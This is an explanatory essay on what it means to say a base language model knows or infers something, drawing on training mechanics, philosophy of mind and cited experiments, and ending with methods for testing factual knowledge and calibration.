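# Do base language models know and infer things? What the words mean and where they claim too much

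## What is a base model, and what does it do with a text?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text and gives a probability for everything that could come next. Developers build one by training the network on an enormous collection of documents, a phase they call pretraining. A base model is a network that has gone through only pretraining. Chatbots start out as base models, and further training turns them into assistants.

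People who work with base models talk about them as they would about a person, saying things like "the model knows Paris is the capital of France" or "it inferred that the author was a doctor". Whether these sentences are true depends partly on what it takes to know or infer something, which philosophers disagree about. It also depends on what goes into the network, what comes out, and what training changed.

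### From text to probabilities

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training starts. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) reports 100,352 possible tokens for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and about 152,000 for Alibaba's Qwen models. OLMo 2's successor, Olmo 3, uses the same tokenizer and is a useful example because its developers released the training data and code along with the finished networks (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Its base model comes in two sizes, one with 7 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and 32 layers, and one with 32 billion weights and 64 layers.

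One run through those layers is a forward pass. The network first replaces each token with a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in the smaller Olmo 3. Each layer then updates every list, partly by drawing on the lists at earlier positions in the text and partly by calculating on the list itself. After the last layer, the network uses the list at the final position to compute one score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax raises *e* to each score and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are the next-token distribution, which is the only output of a forward pass.

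Ordinary software produces text by picking a token from this distribution, adding it to the end of the text and running the network again with its weights unchanged. It can sample, which means picking at random in proportion to the probabilities, or always take the most likely token. With sampling, the same network on the same text may give "Paris" on one draw and "Lyon" on another, so a single completion is weaker evidence than the probability the network assigned to it. The network uses the same number of layers whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a sum, which limits how many calculations it can do in sequence before producing a token.

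### The training loss

In pretraining, the procedure compares the network's distribution at each position with the token that really came next. The measure of error is the loss, the average of minus log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. For a text of *n* tokens:

loss = −[log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] / (n − 1)

The formula is standard; *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), which proposes a rather different kind of network, has the same one. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris." and that it comes to seven tokens, with the full stop. Nothing precedes "The", so six predictions count. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

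| Text so far | Actual next token | *p* | −log *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | capital | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| The capital | of | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| The capital of | France | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The capital of France | is | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| The capital of France is | Paris | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| The capital of France is Paris | . | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The right-hand column adds up to about 13.35, so the average loss over the six tokens is about 2.22. A network that does equally well on grammar but gives "Paris" a probability of only 0.01 has an error of 4.61 on that token and a loss of 2.95 on the sentence. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights to lower the loss, over 5.9 trillion tokens for the smaller Olmo 3. Weights that link France to Paris lower the loss whenever that link helps predict the text, which is the basic reason to expect facts in a base model.

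In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) points out that a network able to represent any function would get the lowest loss by storing the training data as a table of frequencies. The ideal probability of a token would then be the number of times it followed the exact preceding text in the training data, divided by the number of times that text occurred. Izzo compared the Pythia base models (70 million to 12 billion weights) with this ideal, using strings from their own training data and balancing the sample by length and frequency. The match was almost perfect for a fifth of the sample, and agreement generally grew with model size and training, but a long tail of strings showed large differences.

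Such a table doesn't help with a new text, though, because it has no entry for a string that never occurred in the corpus, and even strings as short as 20 tokens seldom occur twice. A base model still gives sensible predictions for new text, so it must draw on regularities that hold across many documents, including facts.

Facts that a text never states, such as who wrote it or when, can help predict its next word. These are called latent variables. For example, a note might read "She came in with severe", which a doctor would continue with "dyspnea" 30 percent of the time and a relative 1 percent. If the two kinds of author are equally likely, the best available probability for "dyspnea" is 0.155. If earlier wording makes a doctor 90 percent likely, the probability rises to 0.271, and the loss when "dyspnea" does follow falls from 1.86 to 1.31. Using clues about the author can therefore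 lower the loss, but a model that goes straight from medical-sounding words to "dyspnea", without estimating who the author is, has the same loss if it reaches the same probability.

That is a reason for some caution about an argument in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They argue that accurate prediction requires knowledge and reasoning. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, for example, they say a network has to understand the multiplication algorithm. This is plausible for consistently accurate prediction, but a network can also reduce its loss on such problems by getting just the layout right, or just the last digit, which depends only on the 7 and the 8. We can work out which abilities would lower the loss, but we need experiments to find out which ones a given network has learned.

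### Likely text and true text

The loss measures how well a network's predictions match the training documents, not whether they are true. Suppose that "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is" occurs 100 times in the training data, followed 70 times by "visible" and 30 times by "invisible". The lowest possible average loss on the next token is 0.61, which the network reaches by giving "visible" a probability of 0.7 and "invisible" 0.3. Astronauts report that the wall can't be seen from the Moon, but a network that gave "visible" 0.05 and "invisible" 0.95 would have an average loss of 2.11, and training would push the probability of "visible" back up towards 0.7.

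Cleaning the data removes only part of the problem. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, note that good textbooks include wrong answers in order to explain them, and they found such passages in OLMo 2's pretraining data. A base model may therefore continue a multiple-choice question with "C" and then an explanation of why C is wrong. A script that extracts only the letter will record an error.

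They also ran an experiment on 13 base models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. One set of 7,600 prompts had the form "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," where "Sam made dinner" follows. In the other set, the middle sentence was "Sam made dinner", from which nothing follows about Ann's lunch. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds with the clause that the middle sentence had not repeated. The exceptions mostly garbled that clause, for instance by changing its tense.

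Chan and colleagues conclude that the valid answers are a by-product of a pattern in the wording. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the output tracks what a writer would probably put next. After "Therefore," a writer is about to draw a conclusion, and in the second set the obvious one is the fallacy. This test could not detect whether anything inside these networks separates valid from invalid arguments.

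### What post-training changes

Post-training trains a base model's weights further, mostly on conversations between a user and an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss formula stays the same but is applied only to the assistant's tokens, though the user's words are still part of the input. Preference tuning raises the probability of a response that raters prefer relative to one they reject. Reinforcement learning has the model produce answers and strengthens whatever led to the ones that pass a check. Ettinger and colleagues used all three to make the reasoning version of Olmo 3.

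Developers select the responses used in post-training for correctness, so the likely continuation of an assistant's turn comes much closer to the correct one. Chan and colleagues infer that a reasoning failure in a base model may disappear after post-training. Likewise, a post-trained model's success at a task does not show that its base model could do the same.

In practice, the boundary between base models and fine-tuned models has blurred. After the main pretraining of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues train it on 100 billion tokens of selected material, a stage called midtraining. They deliberately include instructions and written-out reasoning, and still call the result a base model. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, a 2026 paper, describes midtraining on records of AI agents at work, with only the agent's own turns in the loss, as in fine-tuning. According to the release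 notes for Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, a 398-billion-weight model saved after 10 trillion tokens with no instruction data, most "base" releases include instruction data or some other late-stage treatment. So a recent base model's ability to answer questions neatly may not come entirely from training on raw web text.

### Putting a question to a base model

A base model continues documents, and a question or request on its own could continue in many ways. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. The model continued the line as part of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for code, instead of writing a poem. It filled in the closing brackets and the programming language's version number. Claude Opus 4.6 is a post-trained model, but they report that its completions outside the chat format look very similar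 to those of base models.

One can get an answer from a base model by writing a document in which the answer would naturally come next. Marks and colleagues describe a prompt that opens with fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant responds helpfully, followed by the real question. The choice of document affects what the model appears to know. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three base models and their post-trained counterparts on 59 questions from an American opinion survey. In one condition, the model played a respondent, which for base models meant continuing an interview transcript, and the researchers added up many such answers. In the other, the model had to state what share of people would choose each option.

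They scored both the interviews and the stated shares by their distance from the real survey, where zero is a perfect match. Equal shares across the options scored 0.58. On the interviews, the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model scored 0.44 and its post-trained counterpart scored 0.64. On stated shares, the post-trained model was closer to the survey, at 0.35 against 0.46 for the base model. The base model still beat equal shares, so it contained some information about public opinion before post-training. The 7-billion-weight model did slightly worse than equal shares on that task, and post-training barely helped it. Whether the pattern holds for the strongest models is unknown, because their developers do not release the base versions.

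### Who or what does the knowing

"It knows" can describe the network, a character in the text, or the network together with the text it has written so far. Marks and colleagues had the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a story that shows the difference. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president job. She does not know that David has been seeking the same job for months. By the end, he has given her a lukewarm reference that leaves her with little chance.

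In the story, Linda does not know about David's ambition, but the network that produces her lines has it in its input the whole time. Marks and colleagues say that completing the story requires modelling what Linda and David believe and want. They think it sensible to speak of the characters' beliefs but are wary of ascribing beliefs to the network. That distinction is sound, but one completion is weak evidence about the network, because the friend who turns out to be a rival is a stock plot and many stories in the training data must be similar.

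A base model's false sentence can come from a gap in what the weights store or from a good prediction of what an ill-informed speaker would say. Similarly, a novelist whose character states that water boils at 50°C may have wanted the character to get it wrong, or may have had the temperature wrong too. A character can also have knowledge that the model lacks. In a novel the model writes, a brilliant surgeon may "know" how to do an operation that the model could not describe.

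A base model that writes out intermediate steps can solve problems that it may not be able to solve in a single forward pass. For 347 × 28 again, it might write that 347 × 20 is 6,940, then that 347 × 8 is 2,776, then that the two add up to 9,716. Each line becomes input for the next, so no single pass has to do the whole multiplication, and "it worked out the answer" is true of the network together with the text it wrote. If the prompt calls for the product straight away, the smaller Olmo 3 has to produce the first token of the answer after one pass through its 32 layers.

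## What could "know" and "infer" mean when said of a base model?

Philosophers usually start from an old analysis of knowledge with three conditions. Maria knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia if Canberra is the capital, she believes that it is, and she has a justification for believing it. The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses, but it doesn't exclude all of them. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, give the example of a man who sees a dog in a field and takes it for a sheep. A real sheep happens to be in the field, out of his sight. His belief is true and he has a decent reason for it, but he is right by luck.

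A network can be right by luck too. Suppose its weights only link each country to its most famous city. It will give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" and "Tokyo" a high probability after "The capital of Japan is", but it will wrongly favour "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is". Few people would say that this network knows the capital of France, but nobody could find the problem by asking about France alone.

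### Truth, belief and justification

Of the three conditions, truth is the easiest to check, since it concerns Canberra and not the model. Belief is harder. Fierro and colleagues suggest that a model believes a statement if it has high confidence in it compared with the alternatives, such as other cities. But a model may predict "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is" and "Hamburg" after "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". They therefore also define a stricter kind of belief in a statement *p*, with three parts:

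- the model has high confidence in *p* compared with the alternatives;
- it also believes everything that *p* implies;
- it believes nothing that implies that *p* is false.

No human meets the second requirement, because anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them. Fierro and colleagues also give a looser definition, which they trace to the philosopher J. L. Austin. It covers only relevant consequences and requires them only with some probability. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia should at least deny that Sydney is, and should guess that parliament meets in Canberra. This definition seems about right for people, and researchers can check whether a model meets it.

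Justification is the hardest condition to apply. Fierro and colleagues list several candidates, including documents in the training data that support the answer, a written derivation, and a well-calibrated probability, meaning that statements given 80 percent turn out true about 80 percent of the time. But a derivation written by a base model is also predicted text, and may have little to do with how the network arrived at its answer. Reliabilist philosophers consider a belief justified if it came from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't give reasons for it. That standard suits a base model better, but the same weights may be reliable on encyclopedia articles and unreliable on conspiracy forums, so a claim that a base model has justified beliefs would have to specify the kind of document.

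Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists and found that the two groups prefer different definitions of knowledge. So some people who argue about whether a model knows something are disagreeing about what "know" means.

### Belief and contact with the world

Murray Shanahan thinks that a bare language model is the wrong sort of thing to have beliefs. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he argues that when we give a model the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", we are really asking which words are most likely to come next in English text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, as is "little star" after "Twinkle twinkle", or "the Shire" after an unfinished sentence about where Frodo Baggins went when the ring was destroyed. The first answer concerns a real event, the second a nursery rhyme and the third a novel, but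 the network performs the same operation each time. Shanahan likewise distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

In the journal version of *Talking about Large Language Models*, Shanahan argues that a belief about the world requires an ability to change one's beliefs in the light of evidence from that world. If someone challenges Alice about Burundi, she can look it up or ask a person who has been there. A network with fixed weights can't check anything. Shanahan accepts that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but he regards "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" as a figure of speech. He thinks talk of belief becomes less misleading when developers build the model into a larger system that can search for information, see or act.

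Readers took this to mean that language models are only word predictors. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) replies that he meant it as advice about how to use words, not as a theory of what models ultimately are. He writes that the word "belief" has its ordinary use in a scene where someone walks over to a pot, looks inside, and reports whether it is full of water.

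The usual reply to arguments from next-token prediction is that they confuse how a system was trained with what it can do. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this the redescription fallacy. For example, natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, but some of the animals it produced can do algebra. Millière and Buckner also object that such arguments ignore post-training, but that objection doesn't apply to base models, which have had none. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, complain that people who call models "just" next-token predictors don't specify which capacity is missing. That complaint is fair for many people, but Shanahan does specify one.

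Shanahan goes too far when he writes that a bare model's internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether the words it predicts are true. An astronomy textbook will probably deny that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, while a list of fun facts may repeat the claim. A network could predict both documents better if it had some internal signal for truth and an estimate of how careful the writer is. Experiments would have to show whether any network has such a signal. The Burundi example shows that knowing about words differs from knowing about countries, but it doesn't show whether a network can do both.

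His point about checking is stronger, because all the evidence a base model gets is text that someone else has chosen. The model does respond to evidence within a text. If an article opens with news that a country has moved its capital, the model's predictions for the rest of the article change.

### Belief as an explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists require much less. As Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe the view in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions roughly if and only if the hypothesis that it has them, and is rational, explains its behaviour well. By this test, people have such states but apples don't. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the best-known interpretationist, as saying that anything whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word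 a believer".

Lederman and Mahowald apply the idea to cases where a language model invents a name for something new, such as part of a picture it has drawn with keyboard characters. The later uses of the name are easier to explain by supposing that the model intends it to refer to that part than by going through the details of the network. They count this as evidence that language models have beliefs and intentions. *AI Wellbeing* makes a similar case for simulated characters, one of whom had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. These characters ran on ChatGPT, a post-trained model, with added software that stored their goals and memories, so their party planning is evidence about that whole system and shows very little about a base model.

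It is hard to decide what counts as the behaviour of a base model. The Earth in a completion will be round if the prompt is the opening of a geography textbook, and probably flat if the prompt is the opening of a flat-earth pamphlet. A reader can explain each text by attributing beliefs to its supposed writer, just as a reader of the story about Linda and David can predict Linda's lines from what she believes. This approach attributes beliefs to characters, or perhaps to the network together with a particular prompt. An interpretationist who attributes to the network itself the belief that the Earth is round would have to show that doing so helps to predict completions across many kinds of document, including ones about flight times and satellites that never mention the Earth's shape.

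The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a bolder version, which Millière and Buckner describe. They argue that we reliably recognise when someone is answering a question, and that nobody can do so without beliefs and intentions, so if we find that a model answers our questions, we should accept that it has both. But a base model given a bare question may continue the text as a quiz or a notebook file. The argument is open to doubt even for chatbots. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that a better conversation may only strengthen the ELIZA effect, which is people's tendency to read understanding into a program's words. The effect is named after an early chatbot whose users responded this way to its simple replies.

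An older objection to judging by behaviour alone comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that converses intelligently by searching a giant database of all possible exchanges. Attributing beliefs to the machine would explain its replies very well, even though it only looks up strings. Actual models are not pure lookup tables, as their predictions for new text show. But when the training data already answers a question, a model could answer it correctly by having stored only the string.

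### Belief as an internal state

Others want to look inside the network. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed in 2024 that an internal state should meet four conditions before anyone calls it a belief. Millière and Buckner list them as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Suppose that researchers find a pattern of activation in a base model that seems to mark statements as true:

| Condition | What it would mean for this pattern |
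|---|---|
| Accuracy | It occurs with true statements and not with false ones |
| Coherence | If it occurs with "Canberra is the capital of Australia", it does not occur with the negation |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works for chemistry as well as geography |
| Use | Changing it changes what the network predicts |

Coherence is already a problem in practice, because probes that do well on plain statements can do worse than chance on their negations. People also hold inconsistent beliefs, so it makes sense to treat coherence as a matter of degree.

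The use condition is there because a network can carry information that has no effect on its output. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should agree with "keys". If a probe can read from the activations that the subject is plural, the information is present. The network was using that information if removing it makes the network produce "is" instead of "are". A base model may use a truth signal to predict that a careless writer will get something wrong, so "use" can't mean that the model always produces the statements it marks as true.

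Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models satisfy key conditions of the main philosophical theories of representation. They are less sure whether these representations amount to beliefs, according to Millière and Buckner, partly because a model's outputs vary so much with the prompt. This worry is even greater for a base model, because its outputs are meant to vary with the prompt.

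Some theories add a condition about a state's history. A state can misrepresent something only if it has the function of representing it, and on these theories that function comes from the process that selected the state. Millière and Buckner write that next-token prediction seems, on its face, unsuited to giving a network's states the function of tracking the outside world. They add that post-training may give states this function because it rewards factual accuracy, as Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière have argued. If only post-training could do this, a state that links France to Paris would not be about France until then, even if post-training hardly changed the state's activity.

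This seems too strict. Pretraining strengthened the link because it helps predict thousands of documents, and those documents agree because Paris is the capital. But where most writers are wrong, pretraining will favour their error. It is therefore safer to say that such a state in a base model tracks what writers believe, which matches the facts only when they are right.

### Knowledge as ability

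One can also define knowledge by what a system can do, leaving belief aside. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, say that a language model has "instrumental knowledge" if it responds successfully to a wide enough range of prompts. They think it does this by working out from the context what kind of task is under way. "TL;DR", for example, signals that a summary comes next. People also have what Yildirim and Paul call "worldly knowledge", which draws on a mental model of how objects, places and other people behave.

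Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. All ten answers were right, but when they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", eight out of ten were wrong. The change should not affect a person who can picture the objects. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were as phrases, which works better for common wordings. GPT-4 is an old, post-trained model, so the result is weak evidence about current base models, but changing the words while keeping the physics the same is still a good test.

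Yildirim and Paul think prediction alone might lead to worldly knowledge. A network is too small to store all its training text, so it has to compress it, and one way to compress descriptions of the world is to model the world. There are other ways, and they admit that the step from compression to a world model requires "a leap of faith". Their best example is a small network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, whose activations contained the state of the board. One study of networks pretrained on ordinary text compared the relations between colours in the networks with those people perceive, and found a correlation of only about 0.2. Yildirim and Paul expect language models to have mostly instrumental knowledge, with some partial worldly knowledge.

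Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, argue that a language model is a tool and no more knows things than a map knows the way home or an abacus is good at arithmetic. The knowledge belongs to the people who make and use these tools. They also think that Yildirim and Paul misuse the word "instrumental", which psychologists apply to what humans and other animals learn from the results of their own actions. They distinguish this from prediction, which they think can never give a grasp of what it is to make something happen. Someone who repeatedly watches a patch of light on a wall turn green, yellow and red can predict the next colour without any idea that there is a traffic light outside.

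The argument from tools is weak because serving as a tool doesn't rule out knowledge. A guide dog serves its owner's purposes and still knows the way home. Goddu and colleagues would answer that a dog is an agent and a language model is not. But then the argument depends on agency, and it puts a network that gets every capital right in the same category as one that gets them all wrong. Anyone who wants to know whether a model's answers about Australia are reliable needs a word for that difference.

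The traffic light is a better argument, but training text differs from the patch of light in one important way, because it is full of reports of people changing things and seeing what happened. For example, an engineer cuts the power, the lights go out and cars queue at the junction. A network can learn from such reports which changes usually lead to which results. Researchers still dispute whether this amounts to understanding causes or only to a good record of other people's understanding.

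### Two meanings of "infer"

To a statistician, inferring something means estimating an unknown quantity from data. Take the note from earlier in which a doctor would write "dyspnea" 30 percent of the time and a relative 1 percent. If the two kinds of author are equally likely at first, then once the word appears the probability that a doctor wrote the note is

(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.97.

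If a base model's later predictions fit a doctor 97 percent of the time, one can reasonably say that it infers the author's profession, as long as "infers" means only that its output reflects an estimate of that profession. This use of the word leaves open whether the network contains a separate estimate.

In everyday speech and in philosophy, to infer something is to draw a conclusion from premises. If the note is dated a week before the patient's admission and mentions a drug that only hospitals stock, a reader might conclude that the writer had access to the hospital's supplies, and from this that the writer worked there. People who say that a base model "inferred" the author's profession may mean this kind of reasoning or something less impressive, and listeners tend to imagine the reasoning. Engineers add to the confusion by calling any run of a trained model "inference", even one that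 only adds a comma.

Philosophers disagree about how much the reasoning sense requires. Paul Boghossian, as Millière and Buckner report him, requires the reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion, which a system without beliefs can't do. Nicholas Shea instead draws the line between transitions that depend on the particular content and ones that work the same way whatever the content. Completing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat" depends on the content, while the rule that takes us from "if A then B" and "A" to "B" works for any A and B.

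Shanahan thinks that whether a model reasons is a more open question than whether it has beliefs, because logical inference doesn't require contact with the world. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and nobody has to find a squirgle to check. A model's lack of contact with the world is therefore no objection to saying that it reasons. Shanahan is still cautious, because the model may be imitating the form of arguments in its training data.

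Independence from content is not enough for inference, though. The pattern that Chan and colleagues found in base models' completions of "if ... then" arguments works for any names and any meals, but it produces fallacies as readily as valid conclusions. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum address this with a stricter standard, which requires a rule geared to preserving truth that operates on representations with sentence-like structure. Buckner's standard is looser, allowing inference by similarity and rules of thumb in order to cover animals. A base model could easily meet Buckner's standard and fail the stricter one.

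### Overrating and underrating models

Human-like descriptions are common in the research itself. Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how common by blanking out phrases such as "the model" in the abstracts of papers. RoBERTa, an older language model that fills in blanks, then gave probabilities for the pronouns that could go there. The score for each sentence was

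A = log( [P(he) + P(she)] / P(it) ).

If "he" and "she" together have a probability of 0.6 and "it" has 0.1, the score is log 6, or about 1.8. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic (attributing human traits to the technology) if at least one sentence scored above zero.

They report that the share rose from 34 to 40 percent among 158,847 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024 that mentioned a system, network or model, and from just over 40 to 48 percent among papers on large language models. The axis on their chart of the same data stops at about 30 percent, so the exact levels are doubtful, but both the text and the chart show an increase. In an older collection of language-technology papers, the share rose from 5 percent in 2007 to 11 percent in 2022. Research on interpreting and analysing models, which produces most of the claims about what models know, was among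 the areas with the highest shares in that collection.

Ibrahim and Cheng are mainly concerned with the assumptions behind the words. If researchers think of a model as a kind of person, they will tend to test it with exams written for people and expect it to reason in sentences. Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to also try other approaches, such as letting a network work on a problem in its internal states without producing words. They agree that human-like language has been useful and don't propose banning it. Their counts show that the language is common, but don't measure how often it has misled anyone, because "the model knows the capital of France" is counted the same way whether or not there is good evidence for it.

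One can also make the opposite mistake and put a model's failure down to a missing ability when something else caused it. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn against this as one form of judging models by human standards without good reason. They give the example of asking a model to reply with 1 or 2 to show which sentence is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Models often do better if researchers instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. This is especially relevant to base models, which may not treat the prompt as a question. In another case, humans seemed to beat language models on sentences with nested clauses, but the humans had received instructions and practice. The models matched or beat them after seeing a few examples.

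Millière and Rathkopf call the other form mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a system can't be really competent if its method is unlike the human one. If a network has learned a general way to add numbers, it can add, even if schools don't teach that method.

They also list limited computation among the things that can hide an ability. A model that fails without written steps may still be able to do the task with them. But this can't be used to defend a claim that the model works out the answer silently, because that claim is about what the network can do in one forward pass.

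### Four grades of claim

Freire and colleagues recommend describing AI systems by the specific capacities that they have demonstrated. For base models, it helps to separate four kinds of claim that people make with "knows", "infers" and "figures out":

| Grade | Example | Evidence needed | Shortcut to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Canberra is the capital of Australia | Right answers across different wordings, and for related facts | A guess from the form of the question, or one memorised string |
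| Estimating one hidden feature | A doctor wrote this note | Predictions that shift correctly when the clues change | An explicit statement of the feature, or a guess at the most common case |
| Combining two facts | The author of *Dracula* was born in Dublin | Success on pairs of facts that never occur together in training | A remembered link between the question and the answer |
| A long chain that weighs alternatives | This email is probably a researcher's test, because the other explanations fail | Conclusions that change correctly when any single premise changes | One cue that leads straight to the conclusion |

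If a network is recalling a fact, it should stop giving the correct answer when the question no longer identifies the subject. If it gives "Canberra" a high probability even after "The capital of the country is", its answer about Australia is poor evidence of recall. A network that passes such checks "knows" the fact in the thin sense that even Shanahan accepts when he speaks of encoded knowledge.

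Estimating a hidden feature, such as the kind of author, requires only statistical inference. The model's output alone can provide evidence of this if researchers compare the model with a baseline that always guesses the most common kind of author. To show that the network has a distinct internal estimate of the author, they would also need to find that estimate and change it, as with the plural subject.

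The reasoning sense of "infer" begins with combining two facts. To infer where the person who wrote *Dracula* was born, the network has to get from the novel to Bram Stoker and from Stoker to Dublin. But "Dracula" and "Dublin" occur together in many documents, so a right answer is weak evidence of inference. Researchers need to check that the model can recall each fact separately, and then find or create pairs of facts for which no document could have supplied the combined answer. A stronger test is to replace the model's internal representation of Stoker with that of another author and see whether the birthplace changes to match.

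Claims that a base model followed a long chain of inference often have the least support, although they need the most evidence. Suppose that a base model reads an email offering an employee an easy chance to commit fraud, and continues it with a remark about AI safety tests. The model may have noticed that the company doesn't exist, considered whether the email was fiction or a real crime, decided that both were unlikely, and concluded that researchers had written it. But published tests contain many emails like this one, and a direct association between such emails and discussions of AI safety would produce the same remark in one step. To support the longer explanation, someone would have to make the company real, or make the fraud less convenient, and find that the predictions change as each step requires. Because a model can't rule out a possibility it never represented, they would also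 need evidence that the network considered the explanations it supposedly rejected.

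## How can one test whether a base model knows a fact?

Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space. The simplest way to test whether a base model knows this is to give it the words "The first woman to travel to space was" and look at the probabilities for what comes next. If "Valentina" gets a high probability, the model's weights link those words to that name. But the sentence appears on many web pages, and the model could have stored it as a string of words, much as people can sing a line in a language they don't speak.

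A low probability for "Valentina" is also hard to interpret, because the sentence could just as well continue with "a Soviet textile worker" or "born in 1937". Researchers often put a few sample questions with short answers first, so that only a name would fit. If the model still gives the wrong name, it has failed the test, at least for that wording.

### Changing the wording

A model that has stored more than a string of words should also complete "Q: Who was the first woman in space? A:" and "The first female cosmonaut was called". For a famous fact, though, the training data probably contains every obvious wording. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by inventing facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 base models on 30 paraphrases of each fact and tested them with ten new wordings.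 When the description came before the name, as it had in training, the largest model gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time.

These were no longer base models, strictly speaking, but their extra training was ordinary next-token prediction on short documents, so it is a reasonable guide to how pretraining stores facts. The result shows that a network trained on many wordings of a fact can generalize to new ones. It may not do so for a fact that appears in only one or two documents.

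Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on short articles about made-up categories of animals and objects. Adding rephrasings and inferences written by a language model to the training data raised Gemini's scores, even on questions that just reworded a sentence from the articles. So training on the articles alone had not made Gemini fully able to use those facts when they were worded differently.

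### Ranking the true answer above false ones

Researchers can also compare the probability of the right name with the probabilities of wrong ones, which can reveal a link between a description and the right name even when the link is too weak to make that name the top answer. Suppose that after "The first woman to travel to space was" a model gives "Sally Ride" a probability of 0.30 and "Valentina Tereshkova" 0.10. Its top answer is wrong, since Ride was the first American woman in space, twenty years after Tereshkova's flight. But Ride may be a more common name in the training data. If the same model gives Ride 0.02 and Tereshkova 0.0005 after "The astronaut's name was", then Ride is 40 times as likely as Tereshkova after this general prompt but only three times as likely after the prompt about the first woman in space. The more specific prompt has greatly increased Tereshkova's probability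 relative to Ride's.

The choice of wrong answers affects what a pass shows. A model can rank Tereshkova above Neil Armstrong as the first woman in space just by favouring women's names. That wouldn't be enough to rank her above Svetlana Savitskaya, the second woman in space and also a Soviet cosmonaut. Lampinen and colleagues chose wrong answers that were true of something else in their training data, so that a model couldn't find the right one just by favouring familiar words.

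Popular errors are the hardest wrong answers for a base model to reject, because the training loss rewards predicting them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can pick true answers over common sayings and misconceptions. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5, and post-training then improved it much more, though OpenAI hadn't checked whether the post-training data included questions from the test. The base and post-trained models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, which suggests that post-training mostly changed which answers the model ranked highest rather than adding facts. A base model that ranks a popular error first may therefore still store the correct answer, and researchers have looked for such knowledge in models' internal states.

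### Calibration

The size of a probability is only informative if the model is well calibrated, so that its probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose that a base model answers 1,000 questions:

| Probability of its top answer | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 356 | 89% | 1 point |
| 70% | 300 | 204 | 68% | 2 points |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 50% | 0 points |

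The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps, weighted by the number of questions in each group:

0.4 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.01.

A second model that assigns a probability of 95 percent to every answer and gets 720 right has an error of 0.23. It gets slightly more answers right than the first model, which got 710, but its probabilities don't help distinguish the answers to trust from the others.

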